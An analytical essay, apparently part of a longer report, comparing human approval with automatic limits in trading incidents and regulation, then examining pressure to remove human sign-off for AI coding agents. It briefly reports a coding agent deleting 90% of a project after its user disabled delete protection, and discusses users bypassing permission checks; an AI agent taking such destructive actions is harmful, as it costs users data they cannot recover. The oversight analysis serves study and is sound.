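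Some firms came back with worse prices or smaller offers, and a significant number withdrew. Others switched to manual trading, but their staff could follow only some of the stocks because volume had risen almost tenfold. So few serious offers were left that some sell orders were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers at prices that nobody expects to trade at. Shares in some large companies sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before.

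Each firm's pause probably protected that firm, but the harm came from many firms pausing separately while the market stayed open. The futures halt avoided this because it stopped everyone at once, so nobody could sell at an absurd price in the meantime. A gate that waits for an answer can do damage when other people are relying on the firm to trade, even though waiting is usually the cautious design because an unsent share order can't lose money.

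### August 2015: half an exchange to open by hand

A human check can also create a queue, as it did at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) on 24 August 2015. Each stock had a designated market maker, a firm responsible for orderly trading in it. On a quiet day, the market maker could open the stock electronically. If the opening price would be too far from the previous close, or more than 100,000 shares would trade, the exchange's systems blocked the electronic opening and a person had to open the stock.

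Share prices were falling hard before the market opened that Monday. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Partial Amendment No. 3* (2016) records that 1,682 stocks, about half of those listed on the exchange, exceeded the limits for an electronic opening. Because of a rule that normally picked out unusual stocks, people had more work than they could do on time. Its competitor Nasdaq opened its stocks electronically at 9:30. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility*, a staff study of the day, the NYSE had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45.

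The delay might have been worthwhile if it had produced better prices. *Man vs Machine* (Comerford, 2015), by the head of trading research at the broker Instinet, compared how stocks in the broad S&P 1500 index performed on the two exchanges that morning.

| | Nasdaq (electronic) | NYSE (partly manual) |
|---|---|---|
| Average change from previous close to opening price | −4.83% | −5.00% |
| Standard deviation of those changes | 2.08% | 2.61% |
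| Average change from opening price to 10:00 | +1.01% | +1.49% |
| Standard deviation of those changes | 2.12% | 2.49% |

The market makers' stocks moved more after opening than Nasdaq's did, although they had less time to move before 10:00. This suggests that the market makers had not found fairer prices. The evidence is weak, because the two exchanges list different companies and because the NYSE's stocks moved less on average after opening on the three other turbulent days that Comerford examined. Electronic opening did not protect stocks from the fall either. More than 40% of the companies in the Nasdaq-100 index dropped at least 10% below their previous close within 15 minutes.

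The slow manual openings probably also kept an automatic safeguard from triggering. US markets halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in the morning. The official index used prices from each stock's home exchange, so it counted each NYSE stock at Friday's closing price until the NYSE opened it. The index fell only 5.2% at its lowest, and the market-wide halt was not triggered. But the holdings of a large fund that tracks the same index fell 8% when valued at the prices people were paying across all exchanges. The SEC staff thought the old prices had probably made the official fall look smaller. An index using current prices would probably have crossed the 7% threshold.

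The NYSE kept manual openings for very large blocks of shares, arguing that people on the trading floor could find buyers and sellers for them. But it widened the limits for electronic openings, and widened them further for volatile days. It estimated that the new limits would have left 573 stocks to open by hand on 24 August, instead of 1,682.

### J-Com: the warning that came up from time to time

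On 8 December 2005 a client of the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities wanted to sell one share in J-Com, a recruitment company, for ¥610,000. An employee entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. According to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities* (2005), a warning appeared on the screen and the employee ignored it. A Mizuho spokesman explained that the warning "shows up from time to time".

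The warning was a soft block, and Mizuho's explanation suggests that staff had learned from false alarms to dismiss it, as staff at Citigroup may have done. The order was clearly abnormal, since J-Com had only about 14,500 shares in existence and Mizuho was offering to sell more than 40 times that number.

An ordinary price limit would probably have exposed the mistake, but J-Com's shares were trading for the first time that day, and the Tokyo Stock Exchange could not set a limit until it had an opening price. The exchange also had no system for detecting unusual orders. A hard block that compared the size of an order with the number of shares in existence would have worked even on the first day.

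The staff member noticed the mistake after 85 seconds and tried three times to cancel it. The exchange's computers failed to process the cancellation, and another attempt through a more direct connection also failed. Mizuho bought back most of the shares. InvestmentNews' *$121M award for botched transaction rocks Tokyo exchange* reports that Mizuho put its loss at ¥40.7 billion, or roughly $340 million at the time.

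The exchange's staff could also have stopped trading in J-Com. In 2013 the Tokyo High Court upheld an award of about ¥10.7 billion to Mizuho because the staff had not done so promptly, according to The Japan Times' *TSE 11 billion fine to Mizuho upheld* (2013). The human check failed to stop the order, and people at two organisations were then too late or unable to undo it.

Japanese brokers had good reason to expect this mistake, because UBS Warburg had made the same one in November 2001. It tried to sell 16 shares in the advertising company Dentsu, which had also just listed, at ¥610,000 each, and instead offered 610,000 shares at ¥16. Four years later, Mizuho's safeguard against this error was still a warning that any member of staff could dismiss.

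### Goldman Sachs: nobody objected

Even a hard block is ineffective if somebody lifts it. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs converted provisional orders into live orders for stock options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. The program priced them all at $1 and sent about 16,000 to exchanges before the market opened. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman's price checks were much looser before the opening than during the day, and that the daytime checks would have blocked thousands of these orders.

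Goldman's automatic blocks shut off outgoing orders when messages were leaving too fast, but an employee in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, then lifted several of them by hand. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports the regulator's account that the employee believed he had the authority to do this and that no one objected. Within minutes of the market opening, exchanges had executed trades in about 1.5 million contracts.

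*SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a post on the law blog SEC Actions, adds that staff repeatedly lifted the blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, even though Goldman had already begun cancelling orders. Goldman could have lost $500 million but lost about $38 million, partly because the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades.

Someone has to be able to lift such a block, because heavy trading can also cause a surge in messages. But lifting it is a form of approval, and Goldman had not prepared its staff to give it. The SEC found that employees responsible for the blocks did not fully understand the bank's policies on them. The employee who lifted them seems to have taken his colleagues' silence as consent. A rule against restarting the orders until someone had found out why they stopped would have put the burden on the person who wanted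 to go ahead.

### Citibank's Revlon payment: three approvals and one misunderstanding

Adding approvers does not guarantee that one of them will catch a mistake. Citibank, part of the same group as the London broker, required three people to approve a large payment. On 11 August 2020, all three approved a transfer that sent almost $900 million of the bank's own money to the wrong place.

Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Its software could make this payment only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, the sum originally borrowed, to an internal Citibank account so that it would not leave the bank.

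According to Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting case in New York, one contractor entered the payment, a second checked it, and a senior Citibank manager gave final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, they needed to enter the internal account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", but they filled in only "principal". All three people believed this was enough, contrary to the bank's instructions.

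The software warned that money would leave the bank, which everyone expected because the interest was supposed to be paid out. The warning did not include the amount. If it had shown $900 million, the approvers would have had a figure to compare with the $7.8 million they intended to send, although the Citigroup trader clicked past a correct total less than two years later.

Extra approvers help most when they make different mistakes. If three people each miss one bad payment in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one bad payment in a thousand gets past all of them. But if all three have the same false belief about what a field does, they will all approve a bad payment that depends on that field, however careful they are. The third approver would have been more useful if they had independently worked out how much should leave the bank that day instead of looking at the same screen as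 the other two.

The procedure even misled people outside the bank. Some lenders returned their money, but others kept about $500 million, saying they had thought Revlon was repaying its debt. Furman ruled for them in 2021, partly because he thought it would have been almost irrational to suspect that a bank as sophisticated as Citibank had made such a mistake. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2022.

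Knight is a less expensive example of the same weakness. Five months before its losses, its chief executive had to certify that the firm's trading controls complied with the SEC's rules. He signed a document stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which was not what the rule required. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar drafting error. The chief executive did not notice the error, and all nine believed that the controls complied. The controls did not comply, so even a correctly worded certificate would have been wrong.

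The South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb seems to have required too few approvals. On 6 February 2026 it meant to give customers 620,000 won, a few hundred dollars, in a promotion, but it credited them with 620,000 bitcoin, worth more than $40 billion and many times what the exchange held. Bithumb froze the affected accounts within about 35 minutes and recovered nearly all the coins, although some customers had already sold theirs. It then promised to require at least two levels of approval for such payments, which suggests that one person could make this one alone.

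A second person might well have noticed "bitcoin" where the promotion called for won, but Bithumb's software could have caught the error without human judgment by refusing to credit more coins than the exchange had.

### The mistakes that people caught

People do sometimes stop bad transactions, but these cases tend to become public only when something else goes wrong. In February 2016 thieves who had broken into computer systems at Bangladesh's central bank sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York payment instructions worth almost $1 billion. In one instruction, for a $20 million transfer to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, they misspelled "foundation" as "fandation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing the money along, queried the name, and the transfer failed. The query became public because another $81 million had already reached the Philippines.

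That was a fraudulent payment, but mistaken share orders come to light in much the same way. In December 2001 Deutsche Securities mixed up the price and quantity in a huge order to sell shares in the carmaker Isuzu, but the order did not go through because the market was about to close. The Yomiuri Shimbun mentioned this near miss four years later, in its report on J-Com. A newspaper would have had little to report if staff at another broker had read the warning and corrected a similar order.

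Like the Citigroup order, a list of incidents therefore can't give a catch rate. If traders create 1,000 dangerous orders over several years and approvers stop 990 of them, the catch rate is 99% and the public hears about ten failures. If traders create only 20 dangerous orders and approvers stop ten, the catch rate is 50%, but the public still hears about ten failures.

Automatic limits have the same problem, since a hard block that rejects an absurd order every week attracts no attention. The published cases also over-represent large losses, because regulators rarely write at length about a mistake that cost £5,000. An enforcement order concentrates on what a firm failed to do, so it may contain little about the checks that worked.

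Brokers could calculate a catch rate if they recorded every warning, what the trader did next and whether the order was a mistake.

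## What market regulators require of people and of machines

Regulators seem to have had no catch rates to work from when they wrote the rules for electronic trading, but the United States and the European Union settled on much the same approach. Software must check every electronic order against preset limits. People choose the limits, approve new software, handle exceptions and shut systems down, but neither set of rules relies on a person to approve each order.

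### The US Market Access Rule

Most investors have to send their orders to an exchange through a broker. By 2010, some US brokers were letting clients send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's identification code. In the riskiest version, known as "naked" access, the broker applied no checks before the orders reached the exchange. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know what its clients were doing, and some brokers relied only on clients' assurances that they had suitable controls.

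The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended naked access by introducing Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. The SEC's main argument was about speed. If a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that financial controls "must be automated and applied on a pre-trade basis".

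Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject any order that would take a client, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. The SEC's example of a typing error is a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on value would miss the mistake, while a check on price would catch it. (A limit on value would have missed the J-Com order for the same reason.)

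Some firms asked the SEC to count only completed trades towards the credit limit. The SEC refused, because a client can send far more orders than it can afford before any of them go through. But it let brokers give less weight to orders that were unlikely to result in a trade.

The rule also covers orders that people type. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives its staff's views, manual checks are enough only if the whole trade is manual, as when a broker on an exchange floor takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades in person. Once anyone uses an electronic system to carry out the trade, the automatic checks apply. The staff also rejected "chase and cancel" systems, which send a bad order and immediately try to withdraw it. The withdrawal can fail, as it did when Mizuho tried to cancel its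 J-Com order.

People still have duties under the rule. After its controls block an order, a broker may raise the credit limit if it follows its supervisory procedures and records its reasons. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The rule sets no figures, because a suitable limit for a large bank could ruin a small broker. A broker can therefore set an automatic limit that is almost useless, such as $10 billion for a client who never trades more than $10 million. In its guidance *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists problems its examiners have found. Some brokers set limits that were unreasonable for their business or left certain types of order out of their price checks. Others had inadequate procedures for approving and reversing temporary increases in limits.

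### Europe's rules, from release to shutdown

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6, applies to firms that use algorithms to trade. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

Under RTS 6, someone chosen by senior management must authorise an algorithm before its release and before any substantial update. The firm must test the algorithm away from its live systems and set limits for its first use, including the number of securities it can trade and the size of its positions. The firm must also record who made and who approved each material change.

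Once the algorithm is running, RTS 6 requires four automatic checks on its orders:

- A price collar blocks orders outside a set price range.
- A maximum value blocks orders worth an unusually large amount of money.
- A maximum volume blocks orders for an unusually large number of shares.
- A message limit stops the firm from sending too many orders, changes and cancellations.

The firm must also count how often a strategy repeats itself. After a set number of repetitions, the trading system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This approval gate appears only when something unusual has happened, and trading stays off if nobody responds. Claude Code similarly pauses after three blocked actions in a row. Both depend on the person finding out what went wrong before restarting, which Goldman's staff did not do when they lifted their blocks.

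Sometimes a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked. A pension fund, for example, may intend to sell far more shares than usual. RTS 6 allows the firm to send such an order for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

This exception gives an approver a much better chance than the Citigroup trader had, because requests should be rare, the block has already flagged something unusual, and one of the checks comes from outside the trading desk. But RTS 6 does not specify what information the approvers must see or how often a firm can make exceptions.

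While an algorithm trades, both the trader in charge and an independent risk control team must monitor it. Their systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem. At the SEC's rate of 1,000 orders a second, that could mean 5,000 bad orders before anyone has read the alert, so monitoring can't replace the limits. The firm must also have a kill switch that can cancel either all of its orders or only some, so that staff can stop one faulty program without cancelling everyone else's orders. To do this, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from.

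| Stage | Software's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Keeps a new algorithm within its starting limits | Test it, set the limits and authorise its use |
| Each order | Blocks orders outside the limits | No approval required |
| After a block | Holds back the order or keeps the system off | Investigate and authorise any exception or restart |
| During trading | Sends alerts | Watch for disorder and respond |
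| Emergency | Cancels orders on command | Decide when to use the kill switch |

The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires exchanges to run their own automatic checks on price, value and volume, so an exchange may still reject an order that a broker's controls missed.

### What ESMA expects of approvals and blocks

ESMA started a review after Citigroup's flash crash and found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust. In February 2026, ESMA published a briefing for national supervisors on how to assess firms' compliance. The briefing is non-binding, and nobody has to explain departing from it. Supervisors will probably still use it, because it interprets rules that do bind firms.

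The briefing covers programs that decide whether or when to place an order, set its price or quantity, or manage it afterwards. Using a program only to alert a trader to an investment opportunity is not algorithmic trading, provided no algorithm carries out the trade. For example, the program might flag a share as overpriced, leaving the trader to decide how many to sell and enter the order by hand. If the trader hands the order to an algorithm that splits it into smaller pieces, the exemption no longer applies. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when the program suggests a quantity and the trader always copies it, because ESMA exempts alert programs on the assumption that they set none of the order's details.

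EU law defines algorithmic trading partly by its "limited or no human intervention". According to ESMA, the rules still apply when a trader authorises every order, because an algorithm has determined the order's details. A human-approved system therefore needs the same automatic limits as one that trades on its own.

Under this reading, a trading firm keeps all of its duties even if it adds someone who clicks "approve", which avoids the loophole that Green found in laws about "solely" automated decisions. The briefing can't change the law, so a court could interpret the phrase about human intervention differently. RTS 6 does exempt an algorithm from its testing requirements if the algorithm only makes investment decisions and people carry out all of its orders by hand. According to ESMA, even a firm that uses no algorithms should have controls against mistaken orders.

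Firms that trade with algorithms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks as well. A limit does not count as hard if the trading desk can override it, even with a colleague's consent. Traders should not be able to get around the limit by splitting a large order into smaller ones, and changing it requires a thorough review involving the risk and compliance teams. Another person's approval is a poor substitute for a limit. For example, three people approved Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment.

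ESMA recommends making traders re-enter an order's details to override a soft block. This would help someone who had accidentally typed an extra zero, but it would help less with a misunderstanding like the one at Citigroup, where the trader entered the right number in the wrong field and could have repeated the mistake. ESMA also wants repeated soft blocks to alert the monitoring staff. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a separate review check their reasons. This would give a firm some of the data it needs to judge its approvers.

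ESMA's guidance on split orders is that firms should apply limits to the original order as well as to each piece, and should check that the pieces do not add up to more than the original. This check addresses the kind of fault that ruined Knight, whose router kept trading after filling its customers' orders.

ESMA expects the trading, risk and compliance teams to set hard limits together and justify them with data. Traders should not set the limits alone, because they may want to risk more money than the firm can afford to lose. The firm should test its controls before using them, after major changes and after incidents that suggest they are not working. It should also count how often each control is triggered, although the count alone can't show whether the blocks prevented mistakes or caused needless delays.

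The briefing also covers firms that use AI to generate trading signals, which more traditional software turns into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA asks firms to consider the risks of these signals when designing their limits. It also warns that small adjustments to a model could add up to a major untested change. The AI Act does not currently classify trading as a high-risk use of AI, so Article 14's human oversight duties do not apply to it. EU law thus relies mainly on human overseers for AI in hiring and on automatic limits for AI in trading.

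### Ten firms that the FCA examined

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) reported on ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Most of the weaknesses it found were in the work that RTS 6 assigns to people.

Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms work. At some firms, they knew too little to challenge how the algorithms traded, and some staff understood the pre-trade controls poorly. In some cases it was also unclear who was responsible for those controls. Clear responsibility matters because limits must be kept up to date, as Citigroup's outdated price threshold showed.

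Testing also varied in quality. Some firms put their algorithms through a wide range of simulated crises, but others used unsophisticated tests or too few market scenarios. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations. If the tests are poor, the person who authorises a release has little evidence to go on, however carefully they read it.

Many firms had strong approval procedures. Several departments often had to agree before an algorithm went into use, and some firms first sent small pilot trades to the market and examined the results closely. At some firms, a senior manager had to approve every change, however minor, which could cause approval fatigue if there were many small changes.

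The FCA based its review on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, further data and meetings. It does not report testing the firms' systems with mistaken orders, so its finding that the controls were adequate is weaker evidence than a test of how many bad orders the controls would stop. The review also refers to "some" firms instead of giving numbers, and ten firms are too few to represent the whole industry.

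### Have the rules reduced mistakes?

There is little direct evidence. In *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied the last part of the Market Access Rule, which took effect in November 2011. The new checks slowed orders down and drove some strategies that depended on speed out of the market. The firms that stand ready to buy and sell then had more time to update their prices before faster traders could exploit the old ones, which made trading cheaper for everyone else.

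That is useful evidence about the drawbacks of automatic checks, since the delay seems to have helped the market overall. But Chakrabarty and colleagues measured trading conditions, not the number of mistaken orders. Knight's and Goldman's losses, which both came after the rule took effect, show that firms can fail to comply, but they reveal little about how well the required controls work at firms that have them.

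More research exists on circuit breakers, which restrict trading when prices move too far, whether or not anyone has made a mistake. After the flash crash of 2010, US exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. In 2013 they replaced these with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which calculates a permitted price range from the average price over the previous five minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share with an average price of $25, which can trade only within 5% of that price, between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to buy or sell stays at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

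Moise and Flaherty (2017), two SEC staff members, compared the two systems in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. They used cancelled trades as a rough measure of clearly mistaken ones. In the new system's first phase, cancellations fell among the large companies' shares it covered, but they also fell among the shares it did not yet cover, so something else may have caused the decline. Once the system covered all shares, cancellations were more common than under the earlier pauses. Overall, they found no reduction in mistaken trades.

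The main comparison was between two kinds of circuit breaker, so the result doesn't show that circuit breakers are useless. Cancelled trades are also an imperfect measure, since exchanges cancel trades for other reasons. Moise and Flaherty found that prices tended to return to their earlier range after a pause, which suggests that some pauses interrupted a brief shortage of buyers or sellers. Without a comparison to similar shares that kept trading, it is hard to know whether those prices would have recovered anyway.

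The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made Limit Up-Limit Down permanent. The exchanges supported their case with an SEC staff analysis that found a reduction in extreme, short-lived price swings, but the result depended on the method. In 2025 the system paused trading 10,763 times, 22.5% more than in 2024. The increase could mean that the system prevented more disorder, that markets were more volatile, or that the system interrupted harmless price changes more often.

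Circuit breakers may add to a fall if traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts, an argument that *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) attributes to Subrahmanyam. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 but suffered some of the largest losses in that year's crash. Those countries may have differed in other ways, so the comparison proves little. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found in a computer simulation that price limits and trading halts were usually about equally good at preventing falls. The simulated traders followed fixed rules, whereas real traders may change their behaviour when they expect a halt.

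Better evidence would be difficult to collect. When a rule applies to every broker at once, there are no similar brokers without it to use for comparison. Severe disorder is also rare and tends to cluster. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) examined four market-wide halts, all of which happened in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

There is little doubt that a working hard block will reject an order above its limit, as Citigroup's did with 58 orders. The open questions are how many mistaken orders exceed the limits firms choose, how many legitimate orders those limits delay, and how often the controls are missing or broken. Firms could answer most of these from their own records and by sending test orders.

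### Decisions without a price or a size

Software can compare an order's price with the market's, its quantity with normal trading and its value with the firm's capital. An order's size is also a rough guide to how much the firm could lose, so limiting size helps to limit losses. If the software blocks a legitimate order, the firm can usually release it later, though the price may have changed.

Some other actions share these features. A company could limit the value of refunds its customer service agent can issue, or the number of emails the agent can send in an hour. Limits can also use categories instead of numbers. RTS 6 requires firms to block orders from a trader who doesn't have permission to trade a security, and a computer cluster could likewise stop an agent from cancelling other users' jobs. But someone has to know the relevant category and write it down. A limit of ten deleted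 files doesn't help much if one of them is the only copy of a company's accounts.

Even in trading, some harm is too subtle for these checks. A trader might place a large order to buy shares, intending to cancel it once other people have seen it and pushed up the price. The order's price and size may look normal, but the trader's intention makes it manipulation. To catch such manipulation, RTS 6 requires software to search the firm's trading for suspicious patterns and produce alerts by the next trading day, which staff then investigate. The SEC likewise does not require checks for fraud and manipulation to happen immediately. People exercise judgment here after the trades, when they can see a whole pattern of behaviour.

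Waiting a day is much less acceptable when a single decision can put someone in prison or stop the income they live on. These decisions have no equivalent of a maximum order size either. A benefits agency could limit the number of fraud accusations its software makes each week, which would contain the damage from a faulty update. But the limit would not help the agency tell which accusations were false, so it would not protect a person wrongly accused within it.

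Other parts of the trading rules are easier to apply elsewhere. Any organisation can test software before release, record who approved each change, appoint a reviewer who doesn't report to the person under review, and require a new decision before a stopped system restarts. But it may have less reason to do so than a trading firm, which risks its own money if its limits are too loose. When a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects a good applicant, the landlord can usually find another tenant, and the applicant bears most of the harm.

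## Commercial pressure to remove sign-off, and to keep it in name

Even a company that pays for its software's mistakes has a reason to drop human approval, because waiting for a person delays every action and prevents harm in only a few cases. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act will therefore displace systems that only advise. The essay is partly a reply to Karnofsky's case for AI that only advises.

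### Why faster software makes the approver more expensive

Gwern argues that customers want results, so a company that sells them should beat one that sells advice, unless its product is considerably worse. Drivers use Google Maps to get somewhere, and many would rather not drive. An investor can't use an excellent stock tip that expires in microseconds.

The rest of the argument depends on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that speeding up one step of a process can never save more time than that step takes. Suppose software needs 10 seconds to prepare an action and a person needs 30 seconds to approve it. Each action takes 40 seconds, so removing the approver makes the process four times as fast. If better software cuts preparation to one second, each action takes 31 seconds, and removing the approver makes the process 31 times as fast.

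Keeping the approver also wastes most of the improvement, since software that is ten times as fast cuts the total only from 40 seconds to 31. Gwern expects that companies will eventually accept a system that is worse than a person in some respects because it is so much faster or cheaper. The essay's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm can never more than double its speed if it keeps a person who accounts for half the delay. Gwern finds losses like Knight Capital's unsurprising because no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the process.

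The 31-fold gain depends on every action needing approval. If only one action in 100 does, 100 actions take 130 seconds with the approver and 100 without, so removing the approver makes the process 1.3 times as fast. A company can also run several agents at once, so that some work while others wait. This offsets the delay but doesn't reduce the approver's work. At 30 seconds per request, one approver can answer only 120 requests an hour.

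Gwern also expects people to lose their advantage in quality. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Gwern says that by about 2007, players were increasingly losing through human mistakes, including slips of the mouse. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that adding a person makes results worse when the AI is better at the task. But chess has an agreed goal, whereas someone approving an agent's actions may have information about the goal that the agent lacks.

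The essay also argues that acting makes software more intelligent, because a program that chooses its own data and experiments learns faster than one that takes what it is given. Even if this is true, a developer can let a program choose its training data and still make it wait for approval before it spends money.

Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the shift, but adds that "the pressure will always be there".

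### What programmers do with their prompts

Coding agents are a good test case because users can switch off most approval prompts and the supplier can count how many users do. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the prompts they see. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that lets some commands run without approval. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

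A standing rule can be sensible, for example if it covers only a command that runs a project's tests. Many of these rules were much broader. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command at all and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. (It is unclear whether those are shares of all users or only of users with rules.)

People also hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The analysis covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start.

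The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and they also interrupted because the agent was slow or stuck. The figures don't show how often people stepped in to prevent harm, or whether they did so in time.

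On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, Anthropic's classifier checks actions in place of the user. Anthropic left the setting optional for Enterprise customers at first so that their administrators could review the change. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It also stopped charging customers on those plans for the classifier's work, which removed one reason to run without any check.

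Anthropic removed routine human approval, as Gwern's argument predicts, but kept a check. Auto mode adds protection for users who had been bypassing permissions.

### Does dropping approval make programmers more productive?

Anthropic reports that auto-mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a team can review before accepting. This is a correlation, and people who chose auto mode may have differed from those who didn't. Suppose heavy users ship ten pull requests a week and light users ship five, whichever mode they use. If half of the auto-mode users are heavy users but only a fifth of the others are, auto-mode users average 7.5 pull requests and the others average 6, a 25% gap even though auto mode has no effect.

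Commercial pressure probably still has some effect. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning, though nobody had been awake to approve its commands.

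If auto mode caused the whole 25%, it cut the time needed for each change by a fifth. That saving is valuable but much smaller than the one in the 31-second example, presumably because most of the time goes on planning, testing and reviewing. Pull requests also vary in size and quality, and counting them doesn't show how many the team accepted or later reversed.

Anthropic could measure the effect by randomly assigning the default to new accounts, then comparing how much usable work each group ships and how much damage its agents do. Comparing output before and after August would be less informative, because new models and a growing user base also change the results.

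Automatic approval appears in accounts of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists it as a contributing cause in 80 of its 290 reports about agents and files. In another report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The researchers could judge recovery in some of the cases of actual harm or demonstrated attack, and in 40% of those, the user could not fully recover data or secrets.

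Those 80 reports make up 28% of the total, which is close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with checks bypassed. This similarity doesn't show that bypassing adds no risk, because the full set of reports covers 13 products over two years, 83 of the reports describe flaws that had not yet hurt anyone, and people who complain online may not mention their settings. Without knowing how much work agents did with and without approval, nobody can calculate either accident rate.

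### A click that keeps a stricter rule away

A company can save most of the review time without removing the approver. If the software takes one second and the approver spends one second clicking instead of 30 seconds reading, each action takes two seconds instead of 31. The process is then more than 15 times as fast, and the company can still claim that a person approves everything. The company also has a legal reason to keep the approval step when a stricter rule covers only fully automated systems.

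US debt collectors provide a well-documented case. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts the use of autodialers to call mobile phones without the owner's consent. LiveVox sold a system in which a "clicker agent" clicked a box on the screen to launch each call. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2019) describes a lawsuit by Maurice Collins against a student loan organisation that he said had called him 206 times in ten months, sometimes after he had asked it to stop. Collins argued that the click was not meaningful human involvement, because the agent could not choose the number, skip it or decline to call.

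A federal court in New Jersey ruled against Collins in December 2018. It acknowledged that the human role might be minimal, but held that the system was not an autodialer because it couldn't start a call without the click. The law firm Sessions counted at least nine rulings in the system's favour and none against.

The design was deliberate. In a similar California case the following year, the court record described the system as "purposefully designed to require a human component", according to the trade publication insideARM. The loan organisation that called Collins used a different system for landlines, which predicted when to dial. For calls to mobile phones, the clicker seems to have added nothing except a legal defence.

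The clicker does not meet the definition of an approval gate, because they cannot refuse a call and so cannot stop a harmful one. The court, however, had to decide whether the equipment dialled automatically, not whether anyone had considered the calls carefully. The click has also mattered less since 2021, when the US Supreme Court narrowed the definition of an autodialler to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, which excludes most systems that dial from a list. Mintz's *TCPA Litigation Update* (2022), a law firm's note, reports that a federal appeals court then ruled for LiveVox on that ground and said the need for a click would have been enough by itself.

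A Dutch court took the opposite approach to drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and removed from its app, which cost them much of their income (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). Uber argued that EU limits on solely automated decisions did not apply because people had reviewed the decisions. A lower court accepted this argument, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and applied the limits (quoted by Fountain Court Chambers).

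The incentive to employ a nominal approver therefore depends heavily on how courts and regulators read the rule. If they ask only whether a person took part, a company can avoid the rule at little cost by having someone click to approve each decision, but if they examine what that person did, the click is not enough and the company may have to prove that its reviewers do real work. ESMA removes the incentive more simply by disregarding a trader's authorisation of every order when deciding whether its rules on algorithmic trading apply.

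### What Amazon put back

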